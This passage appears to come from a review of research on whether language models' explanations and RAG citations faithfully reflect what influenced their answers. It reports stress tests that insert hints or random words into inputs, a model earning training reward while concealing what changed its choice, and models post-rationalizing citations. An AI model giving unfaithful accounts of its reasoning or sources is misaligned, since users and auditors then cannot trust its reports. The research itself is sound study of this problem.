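Repeating the third step for every state gives a map of which states matter. The researchers make one map for the answer and another for the explanation, and score how similar the two maps are. On common-sense questions, the largest model tuned to follow instructions came second of six on this test. It came first on a test that inserts words, as Cheah and colleagues do, and last on a test that compares which input words influence the answer and the explanation.

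Activation patching examines the model's internal steps, but it does not check whether the explanation is accurate. An explanation could depend on the same internal states as the answer and still misdescribe their role.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

Cheah and colleagues also trained the two models to mention influential insertions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. After each answer, the model wrote 16 explanations. An explanation scored 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so always mentioning them would have scored 1 only half the time.

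Some insertions were hints about what somebody believed, and others were random words such as "tutorially". The researchers trained the models on e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations, then tested them on new questions from those two datasets and on two other datasets not used in training. The table shows the correlation between influence and mention.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets: before | Familiar datasets: after | Other datasets: before | Other datasets: after |
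|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3 8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |

The gains on familiar datasets were large. On unfamiliar ones, Qwen did very well with hints and Llama improved moderately, but training on random words didn't help either model much. Training on one kind of insertion also helped little with the other.

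Hints might have been easier than random words because the model's answer gave a clue about whether the hint had influenced it. Every hint recommended a wrong answer, so a model that gave that answer had probably followed the hint. The model could do well by mentioning the hint whenever the two answers matched. Such explanations would be useful, but they would not require any information about the model's internal processing, because an outsider who saw only the hint and the answer could apply the same rule.

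One of the published examples also shows that a model can earn the reward without explaining its answer. Inserting "tutorially" into one answer option made Llama choose a different option. After training, Llama repeated the rejected option's wording in its explanation, including "tutorially", but did not indicate that this word had changed its choice. The explanation still received full marks. Cheah and colleagues looked for widespread copying from the question and did not find it, so this may be an exception.

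In a separate experiment, researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether inserted text had changed their answer. The models often learned to do this on familiar datasets, but did not then mention the influence in their ordinary explanations. Models therefore seem to need separate training to detect an influence and to disclose it.

The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they detected no influence, and these explanations may leave out context that a reader needs. The researchers did not measure whether the models became worse at the tasks themselves. They labeled insertions as influential or not before training began, so some labels may no longer have been right for the trained models.

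### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation may also be useful because it helps someone predict what the model will do next, a property called *simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses this property to compare self-explanations with explanations based on deletion.

One study created 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. A small model answered both questions and explained its first answer. GPT-5-mini then made two attempts to predict the small model's second answer, one with the explanation and one without. In both attempts it saw the passage, both questions and the first answer. Simulatability is the increase in correct predictions when the explanation is available.

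Hong and Roth turned the deletion-based explanations into text to make them comparable. They used a method called MExGen, which removed parts of the passage to find what most influenced the answer, and stated the result with a template, for example as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the increase in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
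|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential part, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A whole sentence helped much more than a single word, which may mean little out of context. The rewritten explanations were more fluent but did much worse than the plain template with a whole sentence. Explanations written after the answer added little, while chains of thought were the most useful for all three models.

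A chain of thought can be useful because it contains information about the passage rather than about the model. In one case, GPT-5-mini had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Anyone could use that fact to predict that a careful reader would give no date.

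Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about nine-tenths of the 20.3-point average improvement from those models' own chains of thought. This supports using chains of thought to predict answers, but it is weak evidence that they reveal how a particular model works.

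The predictor was also a language model, and people might benefit from different explanations. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor for Llama, chains of thought still helped most, and the most influential sentence was still the best of the deletion-based explanations.

### Citations that support a statement and citations the model used

Many AI systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which they search for relevant passages, write an answer and cite a passage for each statement. The citations are a kind of sentence-level evidence, like the rationales in SciFact, but the model chooses them to support its own statements.

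*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is *correct* if the cited passage supports the statement, which an evaluator can check by reading the two together, much as SciFact's annotators compared claims with abstracts. Faithfulness also requires that the passage influenced what the model wrote.

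Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalization* for citing a passage to support an answer the model already had. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may remember the answer from training, write "Berlin", then look for a passage that contains this answer and cite it. The citation is correct, and it looks exactly like one from a model that had read the answer in the passage. Some systems do this by design, writing the whole answer first and then searching for supporting passages.

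Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if it is also correct, which is stricter than the usual meaning of faithfulness. If a model misreads a passage, bases a false statement on it and cites the passage, the citation accurately shows where the statement came from but does not meet their definition.

To look for post-rationalization, the researchers had the model Command R+ answer questions from five passages and cite them. They then copied a short phrase from its answer, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. Adding a phrase like "Emperor penguin" does not make an unrelated passage good evidence, so they treated a citation of that passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

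The model cited the altered passage 57 per cent of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55 per cent when the model had cited that passage for something else, and 12 per cent when the passage was chosen at random. These figures cover only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and, as a control, subtracted how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

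The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100 per cent of the time, because the researchers had chosen them for that reason. With the planted words, the rate was 79 to 90 per cent, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of post-rationalization if there were no control. Planting did raise the rate at which the model cited the passages for the matching sentence, by 11 to 20 points.

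For their main results, Khan and Bhuyan used passages that the model had not cited. They also tested three search agents trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows the percentage of statements for which the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
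| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more reliable. R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth was the only difference from the original model that was unlikely to be due to chance. The study could have missed improvements of a few points. It also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the agents had learned to search for their own, so their citations might be different in normal use.

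The original model's rate of 14.0 per cent on Natural Questions is far below the 57 per cent that Wallat and colleagues found on questions from the same source. The missing control can't explain the gap, because the control rate for previously uncited passages is zero. The citation rules may account for some of it. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. The models and counting rules also differed.

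The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites, even when a better source is available. However, neither figure estimates how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A model that answers from memory and cites a matching passage has post-rationalized even if the planted words do not attract its citation. But the altered passage does contain words from the answer, and Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could be a way of following the instruction to answer from the passages.

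A more direct test would change the relevant fact in the cited passage and check whether the model's statement changes. Wallat and colleagues propose this as a condition that faithful citations should meet, but allow for the model switching to other evidence or to its memory. As with the Joan Crawford example in FEVER, a model may have used a passage it didn't need. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead studies how models produce citations internally.

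### How much credit these explanations deserve

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that a model's success at predicting people's decisions and writing believable reasons for them is not evidence that it can identify what produced those decisions. The argument also applies to the explanations models give for their own answers.

A model may correctly predict that someone will refuse a gamble and add that the person dislikes losses. A program could produce the same answer by making the prediction from statistical patterns and then attaching a phrase about loss aversion. To show that the model has explained the decision, researchers need a test that this program would fail. They could describe the same gamble in terms of gains instead of losses and check whether the person's choice changes as the explanation implies. Until such evidence exists,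 Wang wants models to get credit for "the strongest claim their evidence warrants, and no stronger".

Hong and Roth compared the model with other models and found that the others could provide most of the apparent insight into it. The flip test has no such comparison. If another model could edit a review to change the label just as well, a high flip rate would show skill at editing reviews rather than knowledge of the model's own reasons. Kalyvas and colleagues could test this by having models edit texts for one another.

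One objection is that people are also poor at explaining their decisions. Wang cites an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped the outcome of people's choices, and many participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. Wang sees this as a reason for more caution, since psychologists treat such reports as data to be tested, not as direct evidence of what caused a decision.

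Herrewijnen and colleagues put more weight on usefulness. They consider self-explanations highly plausible and "questionably faithful", but potentially *actionable*, meaning they can help people make better decisions. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let the doctor decide. Several models could also argue for different views. The researchers suggest measuring whether people decide more accurately with such explanations than without them, but have not done so.

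This position is closer to Wang's than it first appears. Herrewijnen and colleagues present usefulness as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement, and write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". They also cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. But they reject most current tests of faithfulness as unsuitable for large language models, which makes it hard to know which explanations meet their own requirement of faithfulness.

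Requiring an explanation to be faithful to how the model reached its answer seems too strict for some uses and essential for others. A doctor can check a model's arguments against the patient's records and the medical literature, and a sound argument is useful even if it played no part in the model's answer. But an auditor who wants to know whether the patient's income influenced the answer needs a faithful explanation. Checking the medical argument would not help, because it could be sound even if the model would have given a richer patient a different answer.
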